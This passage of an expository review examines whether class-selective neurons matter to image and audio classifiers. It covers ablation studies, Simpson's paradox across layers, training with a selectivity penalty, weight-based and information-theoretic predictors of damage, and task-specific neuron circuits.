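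The class-level finding also depends on how the network was trained. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to their place network, the largest drops in class accuracy became smaller. Adding dropout to the last convolutional layer greatly reduced these drops in that layer but increased them in the layer before it, and lowered overall accuracy by 2%. Two networks of the same size with similar accuracy on the same task can therefore differ a lot in how much any class depends on a single unit.

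### Comparing neurons within one layer

Amjad and colleagues proposed another explanation for the 2018 result, that it mixed neurons from different layers. Later layers usually have more selective neurons, but removing neurons from early layers usually does more damage. Suppose two neurons in the first layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 4 and 5 points respectively. Two neurons in the second layer have selectivities of 0.6 and 0.7, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing the more selective neuron does more damage, but the rank correlation between selectivity and damage across all four neurons is −0.6, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

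They tested the idea on fully connected networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (images of clothing). They set neurons to zero cumulatively, starting from the top or bottom of a ranking, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing neurons in random order. Each result is an average over 35 or 50 networks with different starting weights.

When all the neurons of an MNIST network were ranked together, removing those with the least mutual information first did more damage than removing neurons at random. The difference was small in one version of the network and large in the version trained with dropout. Most of the neurons with little mutual information were in the first layer, where they detected general features that the second layer needed. The result therefore means that the first layer is indispensable, not that informative neurons are harmful.

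When they ranked each layer separately, the results were largely as expected, at least in networks whose neurons output zero for negative sums (ReLU networks). Removing neurons with high mutual information or high selectivity did more damage than random removal, and removing neurons with low mutual information did less. An exception was the second layer of the FashionMNIST network, where removing neurons with *low* selectivity also did more damage than random removal. Their selectivity measure tends to give low values to neurons that separate groups of classes, like the animal neuron described earlier, even if those neurons are important.

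Some of the agreement within layers comes from inactive neurons, which have no selectivity or mutual information and can be zeroed or shuffled without changing the output. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, only about 70 of 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything, while removing the other 180 had a negligible effect. Telling active neurons from inactive ones is useful for pruning, but it doesn't show that selectivity can rank the active ones. In the fourth layer, about 250 of the 500 neurons were informative, but any network that kept 100 of those could still reach full accuracy, so most of them were dispensable.

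Simpson's paradox also can't explain everything in the earlier study, because *On the importance of single directions for generalization* analysed the layers separately and still found a negative relationship in the early CIFAR-10 layers, though none in the later ones. That study removed single channels from convolutional networks that used batch normalisation, whereas Amjad and colleagues removed neurons cumulatively from fully connected networks. Batch normalisation may account for much of the disagreement, because Amjad and colleagues found the relationship weak in their own networks when they used it.

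Class selectivity may also be the wrong measure for early layers. A neuron that responds only to edges at one angle is highly selective, but its class selectivity is close to zero because such edges occur in pictures of every class. Amjad and colleagues cite an experiment by Ukita in which removing orientation-selective filters from shallow layers did more damage than removing unselective ones. A class selectivity index would not have detected this difference, and the 2018 paper cautions that it did not measure selectivity for features.

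Layers also differ in which classes depend on them. Amjad and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Meyes and colleagues removed a fixed fraction of filters from different layers of a large ImageNet classifier. Removing filters from a given layer reduced performance more for some classes than for others. Comparing selectivity with damage across layers can therefore give misleading results for individual classes too.

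### Training a network to be less selective

Removing a neuron shows only what happens to a network that learned to work with that neuron. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, wanted to know whether networks need to learn selective neurons in the first place. (Morcos had also worked on the 2018 study.) They removed nothing, and instead added a term to the loss that training minimises:

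$$\text{loss}=\text{cross-entropy}-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the class selectivity index averaged over the units of each convolutional layer and then over the layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. Averaging within layers first keeps the later layers, which have more units, from dominating the result.

Lower selectivity did little harm. In a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, training could reduce average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting test accuracy. Reducing it by a factor of about 20, to nearly zero, lowered accuracy by about 2%. In an 18-layer network for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, lower selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested, even when selectivity increased only slightly. Each setting was repeated with 20 random seeds, so these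 differences are unlikely to be due to lucky starting weights.

A network could evade such a penalty in two ways. It could keep the class information in mixtures of units, where the index doesn't detect it. Leavitt and Morcos searched for such mixtures and concluded that the penalty had suppressed selectivity more generally. A network could also add a constant to a unit's activations, which lowers the index but leaves the information intact, as an earlier example showed. Leavitt and Morcos report that a second measure of selectivity fell as well, which makes this less likely to be the main explanation for the lower index.

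The results are good evidence that an image classifier can do without class-selective units, but they don't show that an ordinary classifier makes no use of the selective units it has. A network trained under a penalty is a different network, and it may learn to work without selective units even if removing them from an ordinary network would harm its performance. Fisher and colleagues gave the same reason for keeping model reliance separate from refitting.

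Leavitt and Morcos are right that removing single neurons can mislead when several neurons carry the same information. Their method avoids that problem because it measures something else, so it can't establish how an existing network depends on its selective neurons. Measuring that dependence still requires intervening on the neurons, preferably in groups.

### Silencing selective neurons in an audio model

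In the study of class-specific neurons described earlier, Kawamura and colleagues did intervene on groups of neurons. Their main model had 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each and had learned without labels, by predicting hidden parts of sound recordings. A linear classifier fitted to the model's output then sorted new recordings into classes. The researchers set neurons shared by two classes to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing the same number of random neurons.

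In a test on recordings of acted emotions, they zeroed 22 neurons selective for both anger and happiness. Accuracy fell on those two emotions and changed only slightly on the others. Zeroing random neurons had smaller effects, spread across all the emotions. We would expect these results if the network needs selective neurons to recognize their classes.

Kawamura and colleagues report a different result on music. Zeroing 26 neurons selective for both classical music and jazz caused no loss on either genre, both of which the original model had classified with 100% accuracy. Accuracy rose on country and pop, whereas zeroing random neurons had no effect. The researchers suggest that the classifier had made mistakes on other genres because it relied too heavily on the 26 neurons.

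Kawamura and colleagues take both experiments as confirmation that class-specific neurons have a functional role. The neurons do have one in the sense that zeroing them changed the answers, while zeroing random neurons mostly didn't. But only the emotion experiment supports the claim that the neurons help with the classes they respond to. In the music experiment, the network didn't need the neurons for their own genres, and they slightly hurt its performance on others. The music collection has 1,000 clips in ten genres, so a few clips could account for a visible change in one genre, and the result needs repeating with more data.

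The model had never seen labels for emotions or genres. Across eight data sets, Kawamura and colleagues found an average of 102 class-specific neurons per class in this model, compared with 55 in a model of the same design trained on labelled sounds. A neuron can therefore become selective for a class that played no part in training. It presumably responds to some property of the sound, such as loudness or pitch, that is more common in that class. Whether a classifier needs the neuron for that class depends on what else distinguishes the class and on how the analyst fitted the classifier.

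### Weights as a predictor of damage

A measure based on weights might predict a unit's importance better than selectivity does. For each unit, Zhou and colleagues summed the absolute values of its incoming weights. This sum was the only one of their measures that correlated with larger damage both to overall accuracy and to the worst-affected class. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* reports that the sum was uncorrelated with selectivity in the ImageNet network and negatively correlated with it in the CIFAR-10 network.

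Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, appear to contradict this, but by "neuron" they mean a single weight, one connection between two neurons. They ranked the weights of image classifiers by absolute value, and again by how much accuracy fell when they set each one to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings shared at most about 25% of their weights, compared with the 10% expected if the rankings were unrelated.

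The low overlap is partly due to noise. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, removing a single weight from a large network hardly changes its accuracy, so the ranking by damage is unreliable. Changing many weights at once gave a clearer result. In an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10, adding a fixed amount to the largest 10% of the weights lowered accuracy by 45 points, compared with 6 points for a random 10%. Multiplying or dividing the weights widened the gap, but those operations change large weights more than small ones.

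They also removed the weights in each tenth of the ranking and retrained the network without them. The networks recovered from the loss of any tenth except the top one, and in the larger networks most of the lasting damage came from a narrow band around the top 0.1%. The researchers give no estimates of the variation between runs. For neurons, the study supports only the claim that a large incoming or outgoing connection doesn't by itself make a neuron important.

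### Information that no other neuron carries

The most direct comparison of predictors comes from Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*. They start from the idea that losing a neuron should hurt only as far as the rest of the layer can't replace what it carried. For neuron $i$ they define a vulnerability

$$v_i=\frac{I(X_i;Y\mid X_{-i})}{I(X;Y)}$$

where $Y$ is the class, $X$ holds the activations of the whole layer, and $X_{-i}$ holds those of all the neurons except $i$. The numerator is the information about the class that $X_i$ adds once the other activations are known, and the denominator is the information in the whole layer. Two identical copies of a neuron each have a vulnerability of 0, and each neuron in an exclusive-or pair has a vulnerability of 1.

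The measure sets a minimum on the damage from losing a neuron if the intact network makes the best possible use of the layer. Suppose such a layer carries 3 bits of information about the class, and one of its neurons has a vulnerability of 0.1. Removing that neuron raises the average loss by at least 0.3 bits, even if someone refits the readout perfectly afterwards. The same minimum applies to shuffling the neuron's activations, because a randomly drawn activation carries no information about the current input. The actual damage is usually higher, since the network's own readout stays the same and may use the remaining neurons badly.

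Gutknecht and colleagues trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, each with three hidden layers of only five neurons. They set each of these 150 neurons to zero in turn and recorded the drop in test accuracy. The table shows the rank correlation between this drop and each measure in each hidden layer, from first to last.

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
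| Size of incoming weights | 0.36 | −0.25 | 0.27 |
| Size of outgoing weights | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Standard deviation of activation | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| Mean absolute activation | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.29 |
| Activation times gradient of the loss (average size) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Vulnerability was the only measure with a clear positive correlation with the damage in every layer, and its correlation across all 150 neurons was 0.72. The usual measures sometimes predicted the damage in one layer but not in the next. Activation times gradient, which many pruning methods use, had a weak positive correlation in every layer, but pooling neurons from the three layers again reversed the relationship, giving a correlation of −0.30.

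None of the five rival measures is a selectivity index, so the experiment doesn't show that vulnerability predicts damage better than selectivity does. But it suggests that selectivity fails to predict damage because a selectivity index describes one neuron by itself, while the damage depends on what information the other neurons carry.

The networks were also unusually favourable to the measure, because with five neurons in a layer, each may well carry information that the other four don't. In a larger network that compressed and reconstructed pictures of faces, with up to 2,048 activations in a layer, the average vulnerability was zero in every layer, apart from numerical error. The measure can't rank neurons that all have a vulnerability of zero. Conditional permutation has the same difficulty in wide layers.

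The networks' activations may also have affected the comparison. Most neurons stayed near the ends of their range on almost every input, so the activation measures could barely distinguish one neuron from another. Zero lies in the middle of that range, so zero ablation set neurons to a value they rarely took. Shuffling their activations would have given them realistic values and might have changed the correlations.

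Training strongly affects how much a network depends on any single neuron, selective or not. Gutknecht and colleagues trained additional networks while silencing one randomly chosen neuron of a layer at every training step. The average vulnerability of that layer fell by a factor of about 100. Zeroing one of its neurons reduced accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in the ordinary networks. With all neurons intact, these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones.

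### Starting from the neurons that matter

All these studies start with a property of a neuron and test whether the network needs that neuron. Li and Subramani instead selected neurons by their estimated effect on a task and tested whether that effect was confined to the task. For each of 1,000 examples, they estimated every neuron's effect with a gradient-based method and kept the top 10%. The neurons kept in at least half of a task's examples formed the circuit for that task, and they set the whole circuit to zero.

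The damage was mostly task-specific. Removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's circuit did, or by 26.8 points more with a second way of estimating the effects. Both gaps are far larger than those reported earlier for attention heads and whole blocks of neurons. The neuron circuits of different tasks hardly overlapped, except for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. The one clear failure was the indirect-object task, where removing the task's own neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

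Typically, only about 4% of the neurons listed as important for an example belonged to the circuit for the task. In a model with 229,376 neurons of this kind, the list has about 22,900 entries, and only about 900 of them would be in the circuit. The other 22,000 seem to matter for that problem but not for most problems of the same type. For attention heads and whole blocks, typically 78% to 89% of the list belonged to the circuit.

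Errors in the estimates probably cause some of this inconsistency. Even for the same task and model, the two ways of estimating effects produced neuron circuits that shared only 16% of their combined members. A gradient on a single example gives only a rough estimate of the effect of removing a neuron, so exact interventions might find more neurons that matter on every example.

In one of the models, Li and Subramani also built circuits from features instead of neurons. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split activations into simpler parts. The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits, with gaps of 28.3% and 29.7% of the model's original accuracy, and only slightly more consistent from one example to the next.

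*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, by Oikarinen and Weng, found a similar problem within single neurons. Researchers often decide what a neuron responds to from the inputs that activate it most, but these inputs accounted for only a very small share of the neuron's effect on the network. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on 1% of inputs and 1 on the rest, and zeroing it has an effect proportional to the activation. The effect on each top input is then ten times the effect on any other input, but the top inputs together account for only about 9% of the total. A neuron labeled "dog" because its top images are all dogs could therefore have most of its effect on pictures of other things.
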